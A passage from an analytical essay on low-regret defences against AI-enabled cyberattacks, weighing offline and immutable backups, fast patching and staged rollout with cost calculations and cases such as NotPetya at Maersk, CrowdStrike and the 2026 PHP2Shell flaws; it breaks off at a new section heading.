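Researchers who studied terrorism after the September 2001 attacks used the term "security externality" for a weakness in one firm that puts others at risk. Jackson expects AI to create more of these weaknesses, because a firm that deploys an unreliable AI agent exposes everyone connected to it. Connected firms also have a weakest-link problem, in which a careful firm's security spending buys less protection if attackers can come in through a careless supplier. Each firm may therefore wait for the others to act. Firms can solve this by agreeing to act together, or a government can take the lead.

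In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a political barrier to resilience. Legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate and thousands of organisations must improve their defences. The US government is not good at this kind of work. A president can restrict AI companies with far less help, which makes restrictions tempting even when resilience would do more good.

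These explanations are plausible, but anyone who likes a measure can find a barrier to blame for its unpopularity. Removing the supposed barrier is one way to test them. If hospitals turn down a security system even when a grant covers the whole price, lack of money was not the main problem, and the system probably has drawbacks that its promoters have not counted. A trial in a few hospitals that recorded staff hours and delayed treatments would show what those drawbacks were.

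### Whether today's preparation carries over

A defence with no hidden costs can still prepare people for the wrong threat. Dilling, Daly and colleagues (2015) argued in *The dynamics of vulnerability* that coping better with today's droughts and floods may not be enough to prepare for climate change, and sometimes makes people more vulnerable. They were responding to some climate planners who considered it a no-regret measure. Slides from an earlier talk by the team, *The Dynamics of Vulnerability and Implications for Climate Change Adaptation*, list six reasons, some of which apply to AI much better than others.

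The most important limitation of this justification is that a system that copes with small shocks may fail under large ones. A company might restore its data over a weekend if it is the only victim. If an attacker uses AI to hit thousands of companies at once, the specialists who would normally help will be busy elsewhere. Years of successful recoveries from separate attacks therefore provide little evidence of how the company would cope with an attack on this scale.

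Another reason that carries over well is that society keeps changing around the defence. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can guard against the risks. An emergency plan that works for a power company today may be useless once it has rebuilt its control room around AI. Jackson similarly argues that failures will be extremely hard to deal with if infrastructure cannot run without AI.

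The slides also distinguish coping with routine variation from adapting to lasting change. Water managers used to plan for the worst drought on record, assuming that future droughts would be like past ones. Relying on the past in this way is a greater concern for disease than for cybersecurity. An engineered pathogen might not behave like anything in the historical record, whereas cybersecurity defenders already expect criminals to change their methods, as they always have.

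Experience of ordinary hazards can also lead people to misjudge the risk. For *Drought in urban water systems*, Dilling and colleagues interviewed people at water utilities in 19 American cities. One interviewee joked that the agency was set up for the next drought and couldn't wait for it. A hospital that has recovered from one ransomware attack might feel equally ready for AI-enabled threats, although its staff would have had some practice.

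The interviews also provide the evidence for a fifth reason, that measures taken now can reduce flexibility later. When households have already replaced their wasteful taps and toilets, they can save less water in the next drought. Water managers call this "demand hardening". Five interviewees raised it and disagreed about how much it matters, though none wanted to go back to wasting water. One thought that customers could not cut their use by more than 20% without real hardship and lost production, while another thought there was still plenty to save.

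I would expect this problem to be smaller for AI defences.

Installing one defence, such as a backup, usually doesn't stop a company from adding another later. The exception is a defence that locks the buyer in, such as a ten-year contract with a single security supplier.

Finally, a measure can shift the risk elsewhere. One utility that wanted to store more water against drought realised that fuller reservoirs might increase the risk of floods. In two other cities, utilities lost between $46 million and $54 million during drought periods, partly because their customers used less water. A security product with deep access to thousands of companies can also spread its own failures to all of them, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

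The slides end by recommending that planners, at least in rich countries, talk about trade-offs instead of "no regrets". This goes further than the six reasons require, because a defence that pays for itself against present threats is still worth buying. Planners can test separately how it would cope with a larger attack, for example by running an exercise in which every hospital in a region loses its computers at once.

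### Suspicious convergence

Suppose a government agency has recommended the same five cyber defences for ten years. Its officials then become worried about AI catastrophes, think hard about how to prevent them, and conclude that the best preparation is those same five defences. Gregory Lewis calls this kind of result "surprising and suspicious convergence".

The defence that prevents the most losses today will rarely also be the one that most reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. If every possible defence were scored on both, the scores would probably rise together to some extent, so a defence that did well on one would tend to do fairly well on the other. But many defences would score almost as high as the best one on present losses, and one of them would be likely to beat it on catastrophes. There are also trade-offs near the top, because designing something to be the best at one job usually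 means giving up some performance at another. Taking the sulphur out of diesel, for instance, is very good for city air and does little for the climate, even though many measures help with both. It would be less surprising for one defence to come first on both scores if there were only a handful to choose from, or if the scores were very closely related.

The officials kept exactly the same conclusions after completely changing their reasons, which is suspicious. They may have started with the five defences and then looked for new arguments to support them. This doesn't show they are wrong, but it is a reason to look at their arguments more carefully.

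An online essay, *convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, replies to Lewis with ten arguments that it describes as weak. The essay is about charitable priorities, and claims only that it would not be suspicious if people who care most about the distant future and people who do not ended up supporting the same projects. Two of its arguments are relevant to AI defences.

A catastrophe may already be among the largest threats to people alive today. The essay takes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk as given and puts a person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe at about 1 in 600 each year, more than 30 times its figure for malaria. If this is right, people who care only about the present should want to prevent catastrophes too. But it does not show that defences against ransomware would prevent them. This argument also depends on a disputed forecast,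 and the break-even argument was supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary.

The other argument is that people who try to do good often fail unless they can measure their results. A company can test its backups every month, but nobody can run a realistic test of a defence against an AI takeover. This is a fair reason to favour measures with visible results. However, a critic replied to the essay that good feedback about short-term effects does not necessarily help predict long-term ones.

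A defence can be no-regret without being the best one available, so Lewis's warning does not apply to that label. It applies to the further claim that money meant for preventing catastrophes should go to the same defences. Planners could guard against this mistake by asking one group to list the best defences against a catastrophe before it sees the list for present threats. If the two lists were identical, the case for funding the same defences would be much more convincing.

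### How much present losses can justify

Even when the same defence works against both present and future threats, the right amount of it may differ. Copenhagen faced this problem with its sea defences, and PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, describes the same problem with a levee for Norfolk, Virginia. Recent flood damage might persuade the city to build the levee, but engineers need projections of sea levels and storm surges to decide how high to make it.

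Suppose a region's hospitals are deciding how many shared teams to fund for rebuilding their computer systems after cyberattacks. Each team costs $1 million a year. The first would prevent losses of $3 million a year at today's rate of attacks. Nine more would be useful only when several hospitals are hit at once, which is so rare today that all nine would save $300,000 a year in total. Present losses therefore justify only one team. But if an attacker used AI to hit ten hospitals in the same week, one team would be far from enough.

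The nine extra teams cost $9 million a year and save $300,000, which leaves $8.7 million to justify. If they would prevent $290 million of losses in a simultaneous attack, they are worth having when the chance of such an attack is at least 3% a year. So the hospitals do need a forecast, but it only has to be precise enough to tell whether the chance is above or below 3%.

Present losses provide no justification for some defences. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences, and Kapoor and Narayanan include better screening among their resilience measures. Screening could stop a human attacker, whether or not the attacker used AI, but it does nothing about natural epidemics, so the harm they cause cannot justify it.

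No-regret measures may crowd out more expensive work designed for AI-enabled threats. They are easier to defend in a budget meeting because their present benefits cover their costs, and they use some of the same money and specialists. Once these measures are in place, officials can truthfully say that they have done something about AI, and the pressure to do more may fade.

Climate adaptation gives some grounds for this concern. Dilling, Daly and colleagues (2023), in *The role of adaptive capacity in incremental and transformative adaptation*, note that planners facing uncertainty have often chosen "low-regrets" measures aimed at present problems. They add that adaptation in the United States has mostly tried to preserve existing systems, with little attention to what deeper change would require. Tight budgets and cautious officials could explain both patterns, so this does not prove that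 low-regrets measures displaced deeper change.

Research by Dilling and colleagues suggests that modest measures can lead to larger ones. They conducted 52 interviews about the water systems serving Austin, the Las Vegas area and Tampa Bay, all of which had been through serious droughts. Some responses to drought made later adaptation easier, while others made it harder. When utilities combined new practices with years of public education and cooperation, people's attitudes to water could change permanently, which the researchers regard as a step towards deeper change. Similarly, a hospital that regularly practises working without computers might become more willing to plan for worse emergencies, or it might decide that its drills are enough.

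Planners can reduce the risk of crowding out by splitting each proposal in two. The hospitals could use their ordinary budget for the first recovery team, since it pays for itself. The other nine teams would compete with DNA screening and other specialised work for money from a separate fund, whose managers would have to judge the threat from AI.

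## Offline and immutable backups

Every organisation that depends on computers already has good reason to keep backups, since disks fail, staff delete the wrong folder, and buildings burn down. But backups that protect against these accidents can be useless in an attack, because attackers look for them and destroy them first.

### How attackers destroy backups

A destructive attack usually has five steps.

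1. An intruder gets into one machine, often through a service that lets staff work remotely. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), based on a US cyber insurer's claims, traces 87% of its ransomware cases in 2025 to such services.
2. The intruder steals an administrator's credentials, for example from a machine where the administrator recently logged in.
3. With those rights, the intruder explores the network and finds the backup server, the login servers and the systems that run the company's virtual machines.
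4. The intruder deletes or encrypts the backups.
5. The intruder then encrypts the working data and demands a ransom, or simply wipes it.

The fourth step, which *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) calls "recovery denial", has become routine. The annual report, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, says that in 2025 ransomware groups deleted backups from cloud storage and encrypted the storage underneath virtual machines, which disabled all of those machines at once. In June 2024, attackers destroyed the backups of South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service during a public health crisis, according to a security specialist quoted by ITWeb, a South African news site.

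An ordinary online backup offers little protection against an intruder because the backup server is on the same network as the other computers and accepts the same administrator's password. An intruder with that password can delete every copy using the tools that administrators use to free up space. Folders that synchronise automatically can be even worse, since they may replace good files with encrypted ones within minutes.

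### Copies that an intruder cannot delete

An offline copy is stored on a tape or disk that is disconnected from the network, so no software can reach it. But people have to connect it to update it, and an intruder can damage it while it is connected. Companies therefore rotate several tapes or disks so that at least one is always disconnected.

An immutable backup stays online, but the storage system prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting it until a set date. Some products, however, let a senior administrator lift the lock, so a thief with that person's password can lift it too. An intruder who can move the system's clock forward may also make the lock expire early. Even a well-designed lock may have software flaws, a risk that doesn't apply to a tape stored in a cupboard.

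If a backup system has its own administrators and passwords, an attacker who steals credentials for the main network cannot use them to access the backups. Kutscher recommends combining separate credentials with immutable storage.

The best-known backup rule, 3-2-1, is to keep three copies of the data, counting the original, on two kinds of storage, with one copy in another place. This works well against accidents, which rarely destroy all three copies, but less well against someone with a password that gives access to all of them. Veeam (2025), which sells backup software, promotes a later version, 3-2-1-1-0, which adds one offline or immutable copy and requires zero errors in restore tests.

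### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the moment to which an organisation can return its data. If a company copies its data at midnight and an attacker wipes the live data at 5 p.m., the company loses 17 hours of work. The recovery time is how long the organisation takes to get its systems working again. Managers usually set a target for each, and an organisation can meet one but miss the other. For example, a company may have a perfect copy from last night and still need a month to restore it.

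Suppose a company has to restore 500 terabytes over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second. A terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so the transfer takes

500 × 8,000 ÷ 10 = 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days.

That assumes the link runs at full speed throughout. At half speed, the transfer takes more than nine days, and staff must still rebuild servers and check the data. A company that cannot survive a week without its systems needs a faster way to restore them, or a plan to restore the most important ones first.

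The age of the copies also matters. Suppose an intruder was inside the network for 30 days before attacking, and the company keeps each copy for 14 days. Every copy then postdates the intrusion. The customer records in them may be fine, but a complete copy of a server may contain the intruder's hidden account or remote-access program. Restoring the server as it was may let the intruder back in. The company can avoid this by building clean servers and restoring only the data, but that takes longer.

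In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time between an intruder's entry and discovery was 14 days. In about half of those cases, a company that kept backups for only 14 days would have had none that predated the intrusion. The median for espionage cases was 122 days.

### How often backups work

Most of the recent figures come from surveys that security companies paid for. One of these, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), covered 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Among those whose data attackers had encrypted, 66% used backups to recover it, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom, so some did both. Of all the organisations surveyed, 55% recovered fully within a week and 83% within a month.

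Veeam's surveys are less encouraging, although the company benefits when people worry about their backups. According to Computer Weekly (2025), Veeam found that 89% of ransomware attacks targeted the victim's backups, and that attackers changed or deleted about a third of the backup stores in those cases. ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery* (2026) reports on Veeam's next survey, in which 90% of security leaders believed they could recover quickly. But only 28% of ransomware victims had fully restored their data, and victims recovered 72% of their data on average. These figures are compatible with Sophos', since a company can use its backups and still lose some of its data.

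Sophos' *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024) found that 67% of ransomware victims paid to recover their data if attackers had compromised their backups, compared with 36% if the backups were intact. The median recovery cost was $3 million in the first group and $375,000 in the second. Sophos warns that some of the difference may arise because companies that protect their backups badly probably have weaker defences in general.

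Some evidence comes from outside the industry. Tom Meurs, working with the Dutch police, studied more than 500 ransomware incidents from 2019 to 2023. University of Twente's *Ransomware* (2025) reports that organisations with recoverable backups were 27 times less likely to pay. This effect is much larger than in Sophos' survey, possibly because Meurs looked at backups that victims could recover, while an "intact" backup may still be incomplete or too slow to restore.

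### Maersk and NotPetya

In June 2017, state-sponsored attackers released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. They hid it in an update to MEDoc, an accounting program that companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. One victim was Maersk, a Danish shipping company that carried about a fifth of the world's trade.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says that a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the update on 22 June, and that an administrator with rights across the network logged in to that server on 26 June. The attack began the next day, and NotPetya used the administrator's credentials to spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes. About an hour later, the company's computers were down worldwide. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019) lists 49,000 laptops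 and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers among the losses.

Many of Maersk's data backups survived because NotPetya attacked only Windows machines, but the index of their contents was on a Windows machine. The company had also lost Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records users and computers and checks who may log in to what. Maersk had several copies, all online. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019) quotes Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief after the attack: "We thought we had nothing to restart the network with."

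One copy had survived by chance, because a power cut in Lagos had taken the local office's server offline before NotPetya could reach it. (An account cited by BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* places the server in Ghana.) A local administrator removed the hard drive, and the company's jet collected it. Rebuilding Active Directory still took nine days. Powell thought companies should aim for 24 hours, because they cannot repair anything else until people and machines can log in. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, estimated that the drive shortened the recovery by up to four weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

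Estimates of what the attack cost Maersk range from $250 million to $700 million and differ in what they include. Keeping a deliberate offline copy of Active Directory would have cost far less than even the lowest estimate, because it would have needed only a few hard drives and somebody to update them regularly.

### What faster attacks change

AI has begun to shorten the time between an attacker's entry and the damage. Unit 42 (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found that the fastest attackers it investigated in 2025 took 72 minutes to go from entering a network to stealing data. That was four times faster than the year before, and the team names AI as a cause. In a later case Unit 42 investigated, a ransomware attacker used AI agents to get through a company's defences in under ten hours. The team estimated that human operators would normally have needed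 about two weeks. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* quotes Unit 42's description of the attack as "AI-assisted operational efficiency" rather than a breakthrough in hacking.

Attacks have sped up partly for reasons other than AI. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often hand their access to a second group that carries out the attack. Kutscher reports that the median time to that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. NotPetya took only seven minutes in 2017. AI lets attackers move quickly while adapting to a particular company's defences, which used to take skilled people days or weeks.

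Companies therefore have less time to save their backups once an attack has started. Maersk needed six to eight hours to shut down its network. At-Bay found that many attacks by the ransomware group Akira took only hours or minutes, and that two-thirds of the group's attacks came at night or on weekends. Backups need to be offline or locked before an attack starts, because someone who has to notice the intruder and disconnect them will often be too late.

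Recent backups are more likely to be clean when an attack is fast. If the whole intrusion takes ten hours, the previous night's copy may well predate it, and the company can restore its servers without also restoring the intruder's tools. It still needs older copies, because spies and patient criminals may stay in a network for much longer.

After a faster attack, restoring the 500 terabytes still takes 4.6 days, and people still have to rebuild the servers. Maersk supplemented its 2,000 technical staff with 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, and borrowed cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya had not hit. Few companies could find that much help if many were attacked at once, so each should plan to recover its essential systems with its own staff.

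### What backups cannot restore

Backups don't protect against the release of stolen data. An attacker who has copied a law firm's files can threaten to publish them even if the firm restores its systems quickly. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that 70% of the insurer's 2025 ransomware claims involved both theft and encryption, and that these claims cost twice as much as those involving encryption alone. The share in Sophos' survey was only 16%, but that survey also counted attacks that the victims had stopped.

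Some criminals no longer encrypt their victims' files and only demand payment over stolen data. Coveware, a firm that handles ransom negotiations, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the average payment rose 176% in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.9 million. A few very large payments over stolen data drove the increase, while the median payment fell to $150,000. Paying does not guarantee that the criminals will delete the data. When police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, investigators found that it had not intentionally deleted any victim's data since 2022, according to a Veeam white paper.

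Better backups may have encouraged this shift. The model in *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) shows that coordinated investment in backups can deter ransomware attackers, but the paper notes no such effect on data theft.

Backups also do not keep services running while staff restore the data. At-Bay paid for lost business in about a third of its ransomware claims, and those claims averaged $510,000, compared with $168,000 for the rest. Roughly one incident in ten caused more than 30 days of downtime, during which an organisation has to work by hand or close.

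The third limitation is that backups copy false data along with true data. Suppose an intruder changes a few patients' recorded allergies each day for three months. The hospital's recent backups all contain false entries, and the last clean one lacks three months of genuine updates. Comparing backups shows which records changed, but not which changes were legitimate. To identify those, the hospital needs a protected log of who changed what, and perhaps a doctor to check each case.

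### What backups cost

Storage is the easiest cost to calculate. (The prices and company in the examples from here on are illustrative.) If storage costs $10 per terabyte per month, an extra copy of 500 terabytes costs $60,000 a year. If 1% of the data changes each day, the company needs another 5 terabytes for each day of history it keeps. Keeping 90 days of history instead of 14 adds 380 terabytes, or $45,600 a year. A company that locks the wrong data in immutable storage for a year also has to keep paying to store it until the year ends.

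Restoration drills take skilled staff away from other work. In a useful drill, staff start from nothing, as Maersk had to, and rebuild the login system first, rather than just opening a few files. They also need the backup system's index, passwords and instructions, stored where the attack would not reach them. The drill shows how long recovery takes, which may be far longer than the target.

A company may also need spare machines or rented cloud servers on which to restore its backups. Rough Draft Atlanta's *The 2024-2025 Ransomware Surge* (2025), a promotional article about Veeam's products, says that victims could not immediately wipe and reuse 31% of their infrastructure on average, because insurers, lawyers or investigators needed it untouched.

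Backups create privacy risks for the people whose data they contain. Each copy of customer records is another that somebody could steal, and encrypting it reduces this risk only if the company protects the key. European law often entitles people to have their personal data erased, but nobody can erase a single record from an immutable backup before the lock expires. Companies can limit the problem by choosing shorter lock periods and keeping a list of deletions to repeat after any restoration. However, shorter periods make it more likely that every copy was made after the intrusion.

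### Do backups pass the test?

The baseline is ordinary online backups, which most companies already have. The question is whether adding offline or immutable copies saves enough to cover their extra cost.

Meurs found that Dutch companies with more than 250 employees face a 1.3% risk of a ransomware attack each year. In Sophos' 2024 figures, the median recovery cost was $2.625 million higher when attackers had compromised the backups. Multiplying the two gives a very rough estimate that offline or immutable backups would save $34,000 a year for a company whose ordinary backups would not survive an attack. Accounting for a few enormous losses, which medians leave out, would raise the estimate. Accounting for the weaker general defences of the companies that lost their backups would lower it, since those defences would explain some of the extra cost.

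Suppose the company with 500 terabytes cannot operate without 100 of them, and that protecting those 100 secures 90% of the saving, or about $30,700 a year. A locked copy with 90 days of changes costs $22,800 a year and four drills cost another $4,000, which leaves a net saving of almost $4,000. Protecting the other 400 terabytes the same way would cost $91,200 a year and save only $3,400, so the risk of attack would have to rise about 27-fold to justify the expense. The company should lock its essential data and login system and leave the rest on ordinary backups.

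On these figures, tested backups of essential data are no-regret as long as ransomware remains about as common as it is today. They become more valuable if AI makes destructive attacks more frequent, because attacking faster doesn't make a disconnected copy easier to reach. Strictly speaking, they are low-regret, because the company could lose the roughly $27,000 a year it had spent on them if ransomware largely disappeared or an AI takeover succeeded.

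Untested backups are much harder to justify. If the company cut the $4,000 it spends on drills and its backup copy worked only half the time, the saving would fall to about $15,400 a year, less than the $22,800 it pays for storage.

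## Fast patching and replacing weak cryptography

A patch is a corrected version of a program, meant to keep attackers out. The standard advice is to install it as soon as it is released. Doing so matters more as AI helps attackers work faster, but a patch can also break the systems it is meant to protect, so whether fast patching is low-regret depends on how an organisation does it.

### The race that a patch starts

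Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old code with the new, find the check the developers added, and work out what input it blocks. That input is the basis of an exploit, a program or message that uses the flaw to break in. Attackers can do the same with compiled software, although this used to take rare skills. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation that supports the programming language PHP, says that people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before.

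Defenders meanwhile have to find out whether they use the program, get the fix, test it, install it and check that it worked. Often they have to wait for another supplier to release the fix first. PHP's developers publish source code, which the makers of operating systems such as Debian and Red Hat package for their users. Other companies build products on those packages, and each has to update its products too.

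Mandiant calculated that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Defenders are far slower, typically taking three months to patch exploited flaws, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026. Mandiant's average covers only exploited flaws, though, and attackers never use most of the flaws that developers announce.

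Patching quickly doesn't help against an attacker who finds the flaw first. Mandiant studied 138 exploited flaws from 2023 and found that attackers had used 97 of them before a patch existed. AI could make such attacks more common by finding flaws for attackers, or less common by finding them for developers. In October 2026, PHP's developers knew about a flaw first but could not keep it secret until they released the fix.

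### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP runs on the servers of roughly 70% of websites, including those built with WordPress. The emergency concerned two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell. The first occurred when a request ran out of memory at a particular moment: PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who carefully arranged this could run commands on the server without logging in. The second let one request use memory that had belonged to an earlier one.

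A developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking third-party add-ons. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, and the foundation calls the resulting delay "a structural failure".

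AI-assisted audits ended the delay. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme and found the flaws two days later with the help of a language model. Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying problem on 11 August. Later that month, Google's security company Wiz reported more ways to exploit it, having used its own AI tool alongside Google and OpenAI models. Wiz said the work would have been difficult to do by hand, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026).

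The developers released a fix 71 days after those first reports. They gave it to distributors in advance, under a secrecy agreement, so that everyone could update at once. They also helped firewall companies prepare rules to block the attack.

The secret began to leak before the planned release. On 17 October, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws, and Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of them. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a user of the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' official reference numbers on 20 October. Calif also published a video of its exploit by mistake. The developers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, but the software company Chainguard published its own fixed version more than six hours before they did. Attackers could study that version while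 most PHP users were still waiting for a fix. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of exploitation justified releasing early. Barnes (2026) rejects this defence in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* because those reports did not hold up.

Many organisations closed their websites until they could install the fix. The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline, the Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own, and the operator of Wikipedia disconnected some of its systems. Others spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). With an up-to-date list of their software, they could have checked whether they ran PHP in minutes.

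The internet-scanning company Censys found that about 1.5 million of the 2.6 million servers that reported their PHP version were running one with no fix. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a different count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions that its developers no longer support. The proportions differ widely, and some of these servers may have received fixes from their operating system's maker. But owners of unsupported software generally have to replace it, which takes much longer than installing a patch.

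The feared mass break-ins had not happened by the end of October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher had seen 35 attacks succeed, all against decoy servers set up to make the attack easy. Unit 42 withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. The security firm Trail of Bits had not released its exploit, which its chief executive said worked reliably on ordinary servers.

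On 29 October, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, said that a suspected Chinese group had used PHP2Shell and a second flaw to break into servers affiliated with the US government. The group took full control of 25 servers with the help of AI, according to *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026).

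One round of patching was not enough. In November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

By December, Irei (2026) had asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins does not settle this. The flaws were harder to exploit than people first feared, but many of the most attractive targets also patched or disconnected within hours, and nobody can know what would have happened without those precautions. It is fairer to judge each decision by what people knew on 21 October. Suppose a site would lose $5,000 by closing for a day and $20 million from a break-in. Closing is worthwhile if it removes a risk greater than 1 in 4,000, and it was reasonable to fear a risk that large that day. A bank that loses millions of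 dollars a day when offline would need much stronger evidence to justify closing.

### When the update does the damage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file made the software try to read 21 pieces of information when only 20 existed, which crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

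Some customers had set CrowdStrike's software to stay one version behind. They received the faulty file anyway, because the setting applied to new versions of the program and not to the configuration files the company sent out several times a day. An organisation that wants to test updates before installing them therefore needs to know which ones its suppliers allow it to delay.

Attackers can also hide malicious code in a genuine update. The NotPetya attack reached Maersk this way, through accounting software. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the US company SolarWinds installed an update in which Russian spies had hidden a backdoor. The update carried SolarWinds' valid digital signature, so checking the signature would not have revealed the backdoor.

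A customer who installs every update immediately will install malicious ones just as quickly. In early 2024, someone who had spent two years earning the trust of a volunteer project added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression tool used in Linux. An engineer noticed it within weeks, before it reached most of the slower, more stable versions of Linux, so the people at risk were mainly those using the versions that update fastest.

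Waiting a week or two before installing routine updates gives other people time to discover problems with them. The same delay is harder to justify for a patch that fixes a flaw attackers are already exploiting, and an attacker who controls a supplier's updates could label a malicious one as urgent to avoid the delay.

### How long to test

The choice between patching at once and testing first comes down to two numbers. Testing is worthwhile if

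loss from a break-in × daily chance of exploitation × days of testing < breakage avoided by testing.

Suppose a break-in would cost a company $20 million, and each day without the patch carries a 0.2% chance of one. Testing the patch for three days before installing it then adds $120,000 in expected losses. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the patch is faulty, and that a faulty patch would cause $4 million of disruption if it reached every computer. Testing that catches any fault would save an expected $40,000 (1% of $4 million), which is less than the delay would cost, so the company should install the patch at once.

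If the daily chance is only 0.02%, the three days add $12,000 of risk and still save $40,000, so the company should test first. The decision changes at about 0.07% a day. AI can move a company from the second case to the first by helping attackers build an exploit within hours of a patch. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

A staged rollout is often better than either choice. The company installs the patch on a few computers, watches them for a short time and then updates the rest. Suppose it starts with 5% of its computers and waits four hours. A faulty patch would then cause $200,000 of disruption instead of $4 million. If the chance of a faulty patch is 1%, the expected loss is $2,000. The four-hour wait adds $6,700 of risk in the dangerous case and $700 in the safer one.

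| Approach | Expected cost at 0.2% a day | Expected cost at 0.02% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Install everywhere at once | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Test for three days, then install | $120,000 | $12,000 |
| Install on 5%, wait four hours, then install on the rest | $8,700 | $2,700 |

Staged rollout is the cheapest option in both columns, so the company doesn't need to know which case it is in. But the table's figures rest on the assumption that a faulty patch is noticed within four hours. CrowdStrike's file would have been, because it crashed computers almost immediately, but a patch that breaks the monthly payroll run might not be. If only half of all faults appeared in time, staged rollout would cost about $28,000 in the dangerous case, which is still the lowest figure. In the safer case it would cost about $22,000, and three days of thorough testing would be cheaper.

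Rollback, returning to the previous version, limits the damage from faults that appear late. It also brings back the flaw that the update fixed, and it fails if the computer can't start or if the update has converted the company's data to a format the old version can't read. A recent backup helps in both of those cases. Freelock, a web agency, describes an emergency procedure that skips most of its usual tests but always checks the backups first.

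Some industrial equipment can't follow any of these schedules. A chemical plant may run continuously for years between planned shutdowns, and restarting a controller to install a patch can mean stopping production. Suppose an unplanned stop costs $500,000 and the other figures are the same as before. At a 0.02% daily chance of exploitation, each day without the patch costs an expected $4,000, so the plant should wait if its next planned shutdown is less than 125 days away. At 0.2%, it should wait only if the shutdown is within 12 days. The plant can avoid this choice by disconnecting the controller from the internet or by putting a firewall in front of it that blocks the attack, though it then has to patch the firewall too. In the attack that Dream described, the intruders used PHP2Shell against a firewall's own software.

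### The people who write the patches

A company that can install a patch within an hour still depends on somebody having written it. AI has made flaws easier to report but has done much less to reduce the work of judging and fixing them. According to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, PHP's security team published 15 flaws between 1 July and mid-October 2026 and closed 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and it still had a backlog. Daubois says that ruling out a false AI-generated report takes as long as confirming a real one.

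The team also uses AI to check reports and group similar ones, but people make every decision and write or review every patch. Few people understand the relevant parts of PHP well enough to do this. These developers could drop their other work during the emergency because the PHP Foundation employs them full time. Many smaller projects cannot afford full-time developers.

Paying such people is a cheap way to protect many organisations. If ten engineers cost $2 million a year and a million businesses depend on their work, each business would need to contribute only $2 a year. Few contribute anything, because they get the patches either way, so governments and large technology companies have a strong reason to pay. The 2024 audit that led to the first signs of the PHP flaw had public funding, but the audit alone was not enough when nobody could agree on a fix.

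Organisations usually patch their own systems monthly, with occasional emergency updates. Compared with this baseline, keeping a list of software, staging updates and practising rollback would save an organisation money even if AI made attackers no faster, because staff already waste time on failed updates and forgotten servers. I would call these measures low-regret for any organisation with internet-facing systems. Requiring every computer to install every update immediately is not low-regret, because a bad update could cost the organisation far more than the rule saves.

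### Flaws that no patch can fix

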